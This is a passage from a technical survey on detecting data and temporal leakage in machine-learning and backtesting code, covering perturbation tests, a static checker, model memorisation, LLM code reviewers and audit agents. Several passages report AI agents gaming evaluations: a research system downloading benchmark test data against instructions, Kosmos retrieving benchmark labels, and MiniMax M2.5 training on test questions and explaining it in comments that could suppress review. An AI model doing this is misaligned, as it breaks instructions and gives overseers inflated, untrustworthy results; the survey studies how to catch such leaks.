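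When the features did predict the outcome, however, the test flagged 84% of the datasets without a leak, because it had trained the model on the real labels and detected the model's genuine skill. To look for leakage in real data, a checker has to retrain the model after shuffling. Korkmaz's package does this by default, but the simulation didn't, because retraining would have increased the running time from about 75 minutes to more than 100 hours.

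Korkmaz also tried to find illegitimate features by measuring how well each column predicts the outcome by itself. In the ovarian-cancer study, a deliberately added noisy copy of the outcome scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, too low to reach the warning threshold of 0.9. A second scan, which considers all the columns together, flagged the leaky data. But in simulations with a real signal, it also flagged every clean dataset, because legitimate features predict the outcome too.

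## Can code be shown to use no information from the future?

Programs of a restricted kind can be shown to use no information from the future, provided that someone has correctly recorded when each piece of data became available. For other programs, a test run can expose temporal leakage but can't prove its absence. If a program relies on a language model, inspecting the code also won't reveal what information the model retains from training.

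### Altering the future

In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked code written by a small language model, Qwen3-8B, using a two-run test that alters future rows. They trained the model to write "alpha factors", short programs that turn stocks' past prices and trading volumes into daily scores meant to predict each stock's return over the next ten days. They evaluated the factors with a backtest, which applies a trading strategy to historical data to estimate how it would have performed.

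A factor's score for a given day may depend on prices up to that day, but not on later ones. The detector checks this in three steps:

1. It generates random prices and volumes for a set of stocks and computes the factor's scores for every day.
2. It picks a day T, alters every row after T, and computes the scores again.
3. It compares the two sets of scores up to day T and rejects the factor if any score differs by more than 10⁻¹⁰, a margin for rounding errors.

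A second check cuts the table short at several points instead of altering it, and compares the scores for the days that remain.

Luo, Huang and colleagues warn that language models are particularly prone to indexing errors. Suppose a factor compares today's price with the price 200 trading days earlier, written as `close[t-200]`. No such price exists for the first 200 days, but Python counts a negative index back from the end of the list instead of raising an error. If the list has 1,000 prices, numbered 0 to 999, the score for day 50 uses index −150, which is the price on day 850, more than three years later. This future price helps the factor predict returns, because a stock that will be far more expensive in three years has to rise at some point before then.

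The detector catches this error easily. If T is 500, the altered rows include row 850, so the score for day 50 changes. Cutting the table to 600 rows also changes the score, because index −150 then refers to row 450.

*Cognitive Alpha Mining via LLM-Driven Code-Based Evolution* (2025) describes an earlier test that checks such factors for forward shifts, such as `shift(-1)`, and misaligned time windows. A search for forward shifts could miss `close[t-200]` because it looks like a reference to the past. Altering the prices exposes the leak regardless of how the code is written.

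Luo, Huang and colleagues don't report how many factors their detector rejected, so we don't know how much it catches in practice. All 30 factors behind their main results passed. Four language models also reviewed these factors and returned 120 verdicts of "clean", but none of the factors had a known leak, so the review doesn't show that the models would have noticed one. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) uses a more informative test that pairs each flawed backtest with a clean one differing in a single detail.

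The detector can miss leaks that occur only on certain days. For example, a factor that fills each missing price with the next day's price leaks only where the data has gaps, and randomly generated prices may have none. Even if the price for day 50 is missing, the detector finds the leak only if T is 50. If T is earlier, it doesn't compare the score for day 50, and if T is later, it doesn't alter the price for day 51.

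The detector also tests only the factor, not the code that prepares the data. Luo, Huang and colleagues filtered out stocks with missing values, which typically left 150 to 260 in each period. If this step removed stocks that stopped trading later in the period, the backtest used future information to choose its stocks, and the detector would not detect this.

### When did the information become available?

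The random-price test assumes that everything in a day's row was known on that day. This is true of closing prices but not of many other kinds of data. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes a value's reference time, the time it describes, from its availability, the time when someone could first have known it.

For example, a company may publish its profit for January to March on 5 May and correct the figure in August. A backtest that uses the profit for a decision on 10 April has a leak, even though the figure describes a period that had already ended. Using the corrected figure for a decision on 10 May is also a leak, and it is harder to spot because a profit figure for that period was already public.

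Confusing the two times distorted the scores on a widely used benchmark. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audited four datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark. In one, models predict how a user's listening will be spread across music genres. In three of the datasets, the correct answer dated day 10 describes activity on about day 15. After the model makes its day 10 prediction, the benchmark immediately gives it that answer to use in later predictions. On day 11, the model therefore already has the figures for day 15 when it predicts activity on day 16.

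Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark and released each answer only after the activity it describes. Methods that use past answers lost 3% to 17% of their score, while the scores of methods that use only the record of activity barely changed. The rankings also changed, and the leading method now did best using the activity instead of the past answers.

The benchmark's documentation said that each answer covered the following week, so Wang and colleagues had to work out the true dates from the data. They compared each answer with the same user's activity on each day from eight days before its date to eight days after. The match was closest on one day, and every user with an answer had been active that day, as expected if the answer summarised that day's activity. This worked because the answers summarised activity in the same dataset. A program couldn't work out a profit figure's publication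 date this way.

Once the dates are known, a program can check an agent's results without analysing its code. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to find data on the web and build backtests for a simulated investor. Programs then checked that no row in the agents' files had a date after a set cutoff, that every trade came on a later date than the signal that prompted it, and that any company results behind a trade were public by then.

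Of 120 sessions, 55 kept their data within the cutoff and 63 had no look-ahead in their trades. The other sessions didn't necessarily leak, because an agent also failed if it delivered nothing to check. A five-minute limit cut off 70% of the agents' turns, which probably left many backtests incomplete.

### A definition that covers every date

Fonseca calls a program look-ahead-free if data that becomes available after a decision can never affect that decision. More precisely, for any time t, the program must make the same decision at t on any two sets of input data that agree on everything available by t. This is non-interference, with future data in place of test data.

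The definition covers every date and every change to the data, but the detector by Luo, Huang and colleagues tests a similar condition for only some of them.

### Why no checker can be right about every program

Fonseca proves that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it uses information from the future if programs may use some data values to calculate when another becomes available. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever.

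Take any program M, and build a trading program around it that does the following each day:

- It runs M for one more step and records whether M has stopped. This requires no information about the future.
- It takes tomorrow's price, which has the label "available tomorrow". If M has stopped, it changes the label to "available today".
- It uses the price in its decision if the label says "available today", and otherwise ignores it.

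Suppose a trading program simulates one step of another program, M, each day and uses tomorrow's price only on the day M stops. If M never stops, the trading program has no leak. If M stops at step 1,000, the trading program leaks on day 1,000. A checker that could always tell whether such a trading program leaks could therefore always tell whether M stops, which is impossible.

If a program leaks, a search through dates and possible changes to the data will eventually find an example, although it may take a very long time. If the program doesn't leak, the search never ends, so it can't prove that there is no leak.

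Fonseca says a perfect checker is impossible because availability times can depend on data values, and argues that real pipelines don't need such times. But the impossibility argument seems to work without them. The trading program could leave the label unchanged and multiply tomorrow's price by 1 if M has stopped and by 0 if it hasn't. As long as programs can do arbitrary calculations, fixing the availability times in advance doesn't make a perfect checker possible. It does allow a fast checker that never accepts a leaky program but rejects some clean ones.

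### A checker for a restricted language

Fonseca built such a checker for programs in a small language designed for the purpose. In this language, a value's availability can depend on the current time, fixed dates, fixed delays and the availability of other values, but not on the data itself. That is enough for most ordinary data sources. For example, the date a company publishes its profit normally doesn't depend on the program's other data.

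For each intermediate result, the checker works out the latest availability of any data that could have influenced it. A program passes if this is never later than the decision. In the following example, a program divides a company's share price by its profit to decide on 10 April whether to buy:

| Step | Availability according to the label | Latest availability of the data behind it |
|---|---|---|
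| Read the share price for 9 April | 9 April | 9 April |
| Read the profit for January to March | 5 May | 5 May |
| Relabel the profit as available on 31 March | 31 March | 5 May |
| Divide the price by the profit | 9 April | 5 May |

The checker rejects the decision because the result depends on data from 5 May. A tool that checked only the labels would accept it, because the third step changed the label on the profit but not when the figure became available.

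For data that is later revised, the language has an operation that reads a database as it stood on a given date. A program that reads the profit as of 10 May gets the original figure, not the correction from August, and the checker records the figure as available from 10 May. The checker also rejects summaries that include later data, such as a daily average price that includes trades made after the close.

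The checker goes through the program once, so its running time should grow in proportion to the program's length. In tests on programs with 10 to 100,000 steps, doubling the length slightly more than doubled the time. In Fonseca's first version, each doubling of the length multiplied the time by about 2.6, because the software contained an inefficient step that was not part of the algorithm in the proof. A different bug could make the software accept a leaky program, even if the proof is correct.

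The guarantee also depends on people entering correct availability times. If someone had entered the dates on the Temporal Graph Benchmark's answers as the times when those answers became available, the checker would have accepted the leaky evaluation.

Agents usually write Python, so someone would have to translate their programs into Fonseca's language, and a mistake in the translation could hide a leak. Fonseca leaves automatic translation for future work. The translation would have to be fairly detailed, because the checker treats each calculation as if it used all the data it receives. Qwen3-8B's factors receive the whole price history and return a score for every day. If the translation represented each factor as one calculation, every score would appear to depend on the last day's prices, and the checker would reject even the clean factors.

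### A test on 53 programs

Fonseca compared the checker with two detectors that run the code. The two-run detector alters future data at a sample of dates. The tiling detector runs the program on shifted windows of data and checks whether the outputs agree. The test used 53 constructed pipelines, 33 with a leak and 20 without.

| Tool | Leaks missed, out of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, out of 20 |
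|---|---|---|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run detector | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling detector | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca built three kinds of leaks that a detector could miss. Some occur only between the dates that the two-run detector samples. Others use a future value only to check whether it crosses a threshold. For example, if a program buys whenever tomorrow's price is above 100, changing that price from 120 to 130 doesn't change its decision. The rest relabel future data as already available, and Fonseca says a detector can miss them because the output it compares stays the same.

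The tiling detector probably failed because a program that reads tomorrow's price returns the same result in every window that includes tomorrow. Such a detector is better at finding programs whose results depend on where the data starts or ends.

The 15 clean pipelines that the checker rejected either subtract a future value from itself or pass it to a function that ignores it. The future value can't affect a decision in either case, but the checker doesn't examine what a calculation does with its inputs. It accepted the other five clean pipelines, which tested whether it could simplify expressions such as "the earlier of today and tomorrow".

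These rates are weak evidence about ordinary code, because Fonseca designed the leaks to defeat detectors and most of the clean pipelines to cause false alarms. The proof implies that the checker should miss nothing, so its perfect score is mainly evidence that the software works as intended. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary programs is unknown. Few programmers subtract a value from itself, but many pass a whole table to a function that uses only the earlier rows, which could also cause a false alarm.

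Fonseca also tested nine pipelines based on real market data. The checker accepted the four clean ones and rejected the five leaky ones. A separate two-run test confirmed four of the five leaks but missed the fifth, in a program that used weekly figures before their release. The release delay was short, and at the sampled dates the altered data didn't change which row the program selected. Because the market data are proprietary, outsiders can't reproduce these results, but they can repeat the method on Fonseca's synthetic replacements.

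A system that runs agents could use both kinds of tool. It could automatically reject a program that fails the two-run test, once it has ruled out random variation between runs. Rejection by the static checker is weaker evidence, because the program may only need rewriting in a form the checker can analyze.

### What a language model remembers

These methods check the data that a program reads, but a program that gets forecasts from a language model may also use information about the future from the model's training data. For example, a researcher could give a model articles from 2022 and ask whether a country will enter a recession in 2023, and the model might answer correctly because it was trained on later reports of the recession. Altering the later rows of a data table does not change the model, so the program would still pass a two-run test.

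Research on trading with language models rarely deals with the possibility that a model remembers the test period from its training data. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found that 50 of 80 studies report splitting their data chronologically, but such a split doesn't prevent this. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers, reports that among the papers whose tests may overlap the model's training data, almost none control for the overlap.

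The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can mislead. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, which legitimately helps them predict what happens soon afterwards.

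Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the advantage of recent knowledge from leakage, however many questions a researcher uses. They propose two ways to bring in outside information. The first is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, which suggests leakage because memory of outcomes ends there, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff. The second is to compare the model with another that benefits in the same way from recent knowledge but can't have seen the outcomes.

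To test these methods, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except for articles about the forecasting questions. One copy was trained on articles that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same articles with the outcomes removed. They measured squared error, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). On questions with no articles, the copies performed about equally well. On questions with 64 articles each, the copy trained on the outcomes had an average squared error 0.063 lower than the other copy's.

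Even a vague memory of an event can distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09.

The sudden-drop method detected the planted leakage but overestimated it, giving 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. One reason is that most of the articles reported that an event had not happened, which biased the model towards predicting "no". This bias made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the drop larger.

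Among newer models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear drop, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They measured it against forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. Against models from other companies, the drop was only 0.034 and could have been due to chance.

The same comparison showed no significant drop at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4. But these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger, so they would probably have missed leakage as large as the average in the planted experiment.

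*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) looks for leakage in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Its software splits the explanation into separate claims, looks up when each one became public, and estimates each claim's influence by asking the model for a forecast with different combinations of claims. The table shows the share of total influence that came from claims not yet public on the forecast date.

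| Events and sources | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's cutoff, no web search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Before the model's cutoff, date-limited search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| After the model's cutoff, no web search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After the model's cutoff, date-limited search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The models' training data could not have included events after their cutoffs, so nearly all the leakage in the last row must have come from the search. The search was supposed to return only pages published before the forecast date, but publication dates can be wrong and people can edit pages later. Fonseca's checker treats a search limited to a given date as returning only information available by then, so it could accept a program that leaks in this way.

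Zhang, Chen and Stadie also built a system that checks each claim and uses only those that were public in time. For events before the cutoff, it reduced the leaked share with web search to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the measure covers only the reasons a model writes down. A model could base its forecast on a remembered outcome and give other reasons, so a low figure doesn't rule out the use of memory.

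Other methods examine the model more directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words. It assumes that a model that has memorised later coverage of a date will assign a high probability to one answer. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) needs only the model's answers, so it can audit commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities.

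*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents a method intended to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes while a model generates its answer. In tests with five models and five large companies' shares, the largest average correction to a model's simulated return was −67.1%. A lower return doesn't by itself show that the method removed only memory. But across 11 models, the correction also raised the correlation between the rankings and those for events after the models' cutoffs from 0.78 to 0.85.

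The most direct remedy is to use a model whose training data ends before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models trained on text up to successive years. A simulated portfolio had an average return of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when each year's headlines went to the previous year's model, and 33.0 when all the headlines went to the latest model. Each model needs its own training run on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the results don't show how much an existing commercial model has memorized.

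## How well do language models find leakage when they review code?

Language-model reviewers find most planted leaks when they can read the code and the logs, but they also flag many clean programs. They can consider information that fixed rules ignore, such as the meaning of a column name or the number of participants in a study. Few tests have measured leakage detection specifically, and most of those used small or older models.

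### A leakage checker inside an agent

The agent in *MLE-STAR* sends each program it writes for a Kaggle competition through a leakage checker before running it. The checker gives a language model the whole program and prompts it to copy out the block that prepares the validation and test rows. In the same response, the model must report whether the program trains only on training rows and whether validation or test rows influence the training. If the model answers "Yes Data Leakage", the checker uses a second prompt to get a corrected block, which replaces the old one.

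In the published example, the agent combined the training and test tables, then filled missing values in three columns, including age, with each column's median. The corrected program computes its statistics from the training rows only and applies them to both sets. Ovcharenko and colleagues found the same mistake in other agents' programs. Medians are computed without the labels, so Roth's measurements suggest that this correction barely changed the score.

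In a second example, the agent worked without the checker on the Spaceship Titanic competition and built features from the column it was supposed to predict. As it refined its program, validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The test rows don't contain that column, so the model lacked information it relied on. The leak also misled the agent's search, because an agent that picks programs by validation score will prefer the leaky one.

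This example covers a single competition, and its figures compare the program before and after refinement, not the agent with and without the checker. The developers don't report how many programs the checker flagged or how many of those flags were correct. The checker's prompts also leave out the task description, so the model has little basis for judging whether a feature would be available at prediction time or whether several rows describe the same patient.

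### What the reviewer can read

Luo and colleagues ran a larger test, using research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. The two systems had not trained on test rows by themselves, so the researchers planted that leak by hand, changing the code so that the training set included the test set and editing the logs to match.

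The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025. It was given a description of the task and detection rules written for the fault in question, and had to answer yes or no with an explanation. It was given only the finished paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other. The table shows the percentages of faulty and clean projects that it flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone: faulty | Paper alone: clean | With logs and code: faulty | With logs and code: clean |
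|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Selecting results by test score | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| Misuse of metrics | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Poor choice of datasets | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Average | 47 | 44 | 78 | 30 |

Accuracy on leakage rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, although the two percentages in the table imply 80.5%. Accuracy over all four faults rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. The fault in the second row is a form of multi-test leakage, which the reviewer missed in a third of the faulty projects even with the full record.

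The score for leakage with the paper alone was probably low because the papers contained no sign of it. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and the logs, but not the paper. If they left the papers unchanged, a reviewer who saw only the paper could do no better than guess whether a project had leakage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that papers never reveal leakage.

A language model can sometimes detect leakage from a paper alone, without the code. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) gave six models a 2021 paper on recognising gestures in drone video. The 2021 study recorded gestures from six people, split the data 90/10 into training and test sets, and reported about 99% accuracy. All six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, concluded that the same people were probably in both sets. A static tool could not have detected this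 even with the code, because it would have no information that the rows came from only six people.

But Varga asked the models whether the results were free from data leakage, and directed them to the evaluation protocol and the learning curves. Varga also didn't give them a comparable paper with a sound split, so a model that answered "leakage" to every paper would have done equally well. Critiques of the gesture paper already existed and may have been in the models' training data.

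The leak that Luo and colleagues planted, which put the whole test set in the training set, is also among the easiest to recognise in code. A reviewer that catches it may still miss a feature selector fitted before the data is split. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is much weaker than current models. The 83% could therefore be too high or too low for a current model reviewing ordinary agents' code.

### How many flags are right?

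Half of the projects in this test contained leaks, which is unlikely to be true of most collections of code. In a collection where leaks are rarer, a larger share of the reviewer's flags will be wrong.

Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 agent runs, 100 of which leak. It flags 83% of the leaky runs (83) and 22% of the 900 clean ones (198). Only 83 of its 281 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of leaky runs.

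| Share of runs that leak | Leaky runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 218 | 4% |
| 10% | 83 | 198 | 30% |
| 30% | 249 | 154 | 62% |
| 50% | 415 | 110 | 79% |

The 22% false-alarm rate comes from about 100 clean cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 31%. With that range, if one run in ten leaks, between 23% and 38% of the flags would be right.

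Such a reviewer can still save work. A person who reads only the 281 flagged runs will find 83 of the 100 leaks after reading 28% of the code. Of the 719 unflagged runs, 17 (2.4%) leak, compared with 10% of all runs. The flags may be good enough for deciding which runs to read first, but automatically rejecting every flagged run would discard more than a fifth of the sound ones.

Reducing false alarms would help more than finding the remaining leaks. Assuming one run in ten leaks, 34% of the reviewer's flags would be correct if it caught every leak but still flagged 22% of clean runs. If it still caught 83% of leaks but flagged only 11% of clean runs, 46% of its flags would be correct.

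One could review each run twice and count only the runs that both reviews flag. If the reviews' errors were independent, both would flag 69% of the leaky runs and 5% of the clean ones, and 61% of the runs flagged by both would be leaky. But two reviews by the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Checking for several faults, however, makes a false alarm more likely. At the false-alarm rates Luo and colleagues measured, and again assuming independent errors, a run free of all four faults would have only a 23% chance of passing all four checks.

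Static analysis raises far fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues' tool flagged 68% of leaks and 0.4% of clean items. At those rates, about 94% of its flags would be right if one item in ten had a leak. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues counted each kind of leak in a notebook as a separate item, while Luo and colleagues counted whole projects.

### One narrow question at a time

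Samsonau tried to make language-model review cheaper and more precise by dividing the work between large and small models. In scicode-lint, a large model (mostly Claude Opus 4.6) writes the detection questions in advance, and a small one (Qwen3-8B) answers them about each file on a single graphics card in the researcher's own computer. The 66 questions cover mistakes in scientific Python code, of which leakage is only one kind.

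Each question covers one mistake and comes with at least three test files that contain it and three that don't. In the scaling question, for example, the model must look for a scaler fitted before the split, or for training and test tables joined before the program computes an average. The question also lists exceptions, such as averages loaded from a settings file.

Under one of these exceptions, the model should not report a fault if a comment in the code states that the step is intentional. This is risky for agents' code because an agent could prevent a report by explaining what it did, even if the explanation is wrong. Agents do write such comments, as MiniMax M2.5 did when it trained on test questions.

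Samsonau tested the leakage questions on the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labelled by hand, so the results can be compared with those of their static tool. Samsonau doesn't say how many of the notebooks the test used, so small differences may not mean much.

| Leak | Static tool: recall | scicode-lint: recall | scicode-lint: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 75% | 100% | 65% |
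| Multi-test | about 60% | 18% | 80% |
| Overlap | 88% | 0% | – |

The small model found all the preprocessing leaks, but about a third of its flags were wrong. It may have an advantage over the static tool here because it can recognise a scaling step in a library that no one has listed in advance. It did badly on the two kinds of leak that require following particular rows or models through a long program. The static tool follows them systematically, and its overall precision was 98%.

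On code from published papers, precision was lower for leakage than for most other mistakes. Samsonau ran all 66 questions on 119 files from 38 papers that apply machine learning to science, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the findings. The model accepted 85 of the 137 findings (62%), but only 5 of the 21 (24%) in the most serious category, which includes data leakage.

The 62% is somewhat flattering, because Samsonau had used the errors on these same papers to improve the questions. Over three rounds, the precision had risen from 20% to 45% and then to 62%. On 45 files from papers set aside for a final test, it was 54%. The results there varied widely by category:

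| Category | Precision on the final test files |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility, such as missing random seeds | 67% |
| Running a trained model | 62% |
| Performance, such as slow loops | 25% |
| Training a model | 11% |

Leakage questions probably belong to the last category. These figures depend on the judgement of a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the questions. Recall on the published code is unknown because nobody has searched it for all its mistakes.

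Accuracy was 97.7% on the questions' own test files, far above any result on real code. Samsonau attributes the gap to real programs' varied styles and structures. The tool also examines one file at a time, and fragments of larger programs caused many false alarms. Samsonau therefore excluded them from the trial, which left only 13% of the eligible files. Agents' multi-file projects would have the same problem with false alarms.

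### Do newer models raise fewer false alarms?

Better models don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a code-review test in which the developers planted defects in scientific programs and also submitted 69 changes without planted defects. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes.

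GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects (98%) but also rejected the most clean changes (58%). At these rates, if one change in ten had a defect, only about 16% of its rejections would be correct. The developers still chose it for their system because they considered missed defects worse than extra rounds of review.

"False alarm" may be too harsh a term for these rejections. The GPT models judged the tests inadequate in every change they falsely rejected, and most of the objections were about real weaknesses. The reviewers were deciding whether a change was good enough to accept, which is a broader question than whether it contains a particular mistake. Someone looking for leakage would still have to read all these objections to find the relevant ones.

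Results are similar for statistical scripts. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Chelate and Heuer found that model reviewers caught planted flaws almost every time but also flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports much lower figures, but it measures the share of a reviewer's flags that are clearly false, not the share of clean papers that receive a flag. On 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false for six of nine systems. GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on these papers, of which 12 were clearly false, or 0.8 per paper. A more structured prompt reduced its clearly false flags to 9 and its total flags to 69, so the clearly false share rose from 9% to 13%.

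None of these three tests focuses on leakage. A convincing test would give current models programs written by agents, each with and without a leak but otherwise identical. It would measure detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of leak. No such test appears to exist yet.

### Searching an agent's records

A project that runs for days can produce more code and logs than a model can read at once, so a reviewer must also find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed to make this easier. After each step, the system saves a checkpoint containing the question under study, a report on the result and the agents' conversations. It also keeps every version of the code. Audit agents answer questions about the research by searching these records, which they cannot change.

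Queen and colleagues tested the audit agents on projects in which three systems had built programs to classify variable stars. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that had not taken place. They did this five times for each system with different sets of claims. An auditor then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

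GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 as the auditor when it had DiscoveryAgent's records as evidence. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if the auditor flags every altered claim and no others. Scores were lower with records from Kosmos, another automated research system, and from a general coding agent, especially when the auditor was a smaller model. When the auditor saw only the reports, the scores were 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

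Those last scores are low probably because the auditor labelled most claims as uncertain when it had no evidence. That is sensible, but it counted as a failure to flag them, so the scores don't mean that the auditor was usually wrong. For comparison, an auditor that flagged every claim would have an F1 of 0.67, because half of the claims were altered.

Auditors can miss errors when the evidence is scattered across the records. The coding agent had warned in its original report that the same validation set was used both to choose the model and to score it, which is multi-test leakage. The altered report left out this warning, and all three auditors failed to notice, although the evidence was still in the records of separate experiments. In the Kosmos records, only 3 of 6 auditors noticed that a data coverage figure had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the main summary didn't give the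 true value and only pointed to another file that did.

The three systems did different research and made different claims, so DiscoveryAgent's better score may not be due to its records alone. Queen and colleagues adjusted for how hard the altered claims were to spot, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained. A stricter test would audit the same claims twice, before and after reorganising one project's records. Queen and colleagues' test measures whether a report matches its records, so if an agent leaks test data and accurately reports the resulting score, its claims about that score will count as supported.

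Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find 36 planted errors in a paper written by their system. Four had the code but could not use AI tools, and they found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5, so even they missed about 90% of the errors on average. The study doesn't separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of AI help.

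In a project on predicting how mutations affect proteins, an audit agent found a real leak. It examined stored predictions that the system was using and traced them to a download of the benchmark's test data. The system had downloaded the data despite an instruction not to. The records showed in which round this had happened, so Queen and colleagues could restore the checkpoint from the end of round 5, block the relevant web addresses and rerun from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

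Static analysis would probably not have found this leak, because the code may not show that a downloaded file contains test answers. A two-run test would have had nothing to alter, because the files given to the system did not include the test rows. However, the records did include the command that downloaded them. Kosmos had also retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet, and Queen and colleagues excluded it from that comparison.

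### Combining reviewers with fixed checks

The evidence suggests a division of labour based on what each method can see:

| Task | Static analysis | Language-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow data through a long program | Systematic, if it knows the functions | Unreliable in the small model tested |
| Recognise an unlisted or home-made function | No | Often possible |
| Use the meaning of columns or the text of a paper | No | Yes, if the prompt includes it |
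| Find downloads and discarded attempts in logs | No | Yes, but it can miss scattered evidence |
| Give the same answer each time | Yes | Not necessarily |

Samsonau warns that repeated runs of a language model can produce different findings and that small changes in a question's wording can shift precision and recall substantially. Fixed rules avoid this problem and are also more accurate when the rule can be stated exactly. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares the two approaches on research claims with planted faults, giving both the same evidence. A fixed program judged all 504 cases correctly, while two language models judged 458 and 385 correctly. Neither the program nor the models raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls, and the program was nine to ten times faster.

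A two-run test can also settle some of a reviewer's flags, such as a report that a scaler used test rows. This would remove many false alarms about preprocessing without taking up anyone's time. Someone would still have to check a flag such as "these recordings may come from the same six people" against the source of the data.

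## Can a programming interface reject leaky code?

A programming interface can reject some leaky steps when a program tries to run them, but only if the program does all its work through that interface. Rejecting a step prevents the leaky score from being produced, so nobody has to find it afterwards.

Widely used libraries already prevent one kind of leak. A pipeline in scikit-learn joins preprocessing steps and a model into one object. Fitting the pipeline fits every step on the same rows, and making predictions applies the fitted steps to new rows without refitting. During cross-validation, the library repeats the scaling or feature selection in each round, using only that round's training data. In the random-data program, this brings the accuracy back to chance.

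The protection covers only the steps inside the pipeline. Ovcharenko and colleagues point out that a scikit-learn pipeline applies a linear sequence of steps to one table with a fixed number of rows. Programs therefore have to join tables, filter rows and compute group totals outside the pipeline. DataOps, a feature of the skrub library, records such operations as a graph and turns the graph into one object that a program can fit and use for predictions. This extends the protection to more of the data preparation.

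Neither tool limits how often a program scores models on the test set. The R framework tidymodels has a function meant for a single final evaluation, but users can bypass it and score the test set again without an error.

### Eight operations

In *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, Roth proposes an interface that does enforce this limit, with versions in Python and R. It has eight operations:

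| Operation | What it does | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| split | Divides a table into training, validation and test sets | Any table |
| cv | Sets up the rounds of cross-validation | Training, or training and validation combined |
| prepare | Fits preprocessing steps | Training or validation |
| fit | Trains a model | Training or validation |
| predict | Applies a model | Any table |
| explain | Reports how features affect a model | Any table |
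| evaluate | Scores a model during development, as often as needed | Training or validation |
| assess | Gives the final score | Test, once |

The split operation gives each set a tag, such as "train" or "test", and stores the tag in a registry with a fingerprint computed from the set's contents. Most later operations look up the fingerprint and reject data with the wrong tag or none.

Four rules follow from this. A program may assess each test set only once, whichever model it uses. It must prepare data after the split and separately in each round of cross-validation. It can't pass an operation the wrong kind of input, such as test data for training. And it can't train on a table that didn't come from a split. In Roth's measurements, the first rule targets one of the most damaging leaks, and the second targets a nearly harmless one.

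The distinction between "evaluate" and "assess" comes from education research, which separates feedback for improving a piece of work from a final judgement of it. Roth argues that machine-learning libraries blur the two. For instance, scikit-learn's cross-validation reports a "test score" that developers use to improve their models.

### The same comparison in both interfaces

This scikit-learn program compares two models on the test set:

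```
X_tr, X_te, y_tr, y_te = train_test_split(X, y)
for model in [LogisticRegression(), RandomForestClassifier()]:
    model.fit(X_tr, y_tr)
    print(model.score(X_te, y_te))
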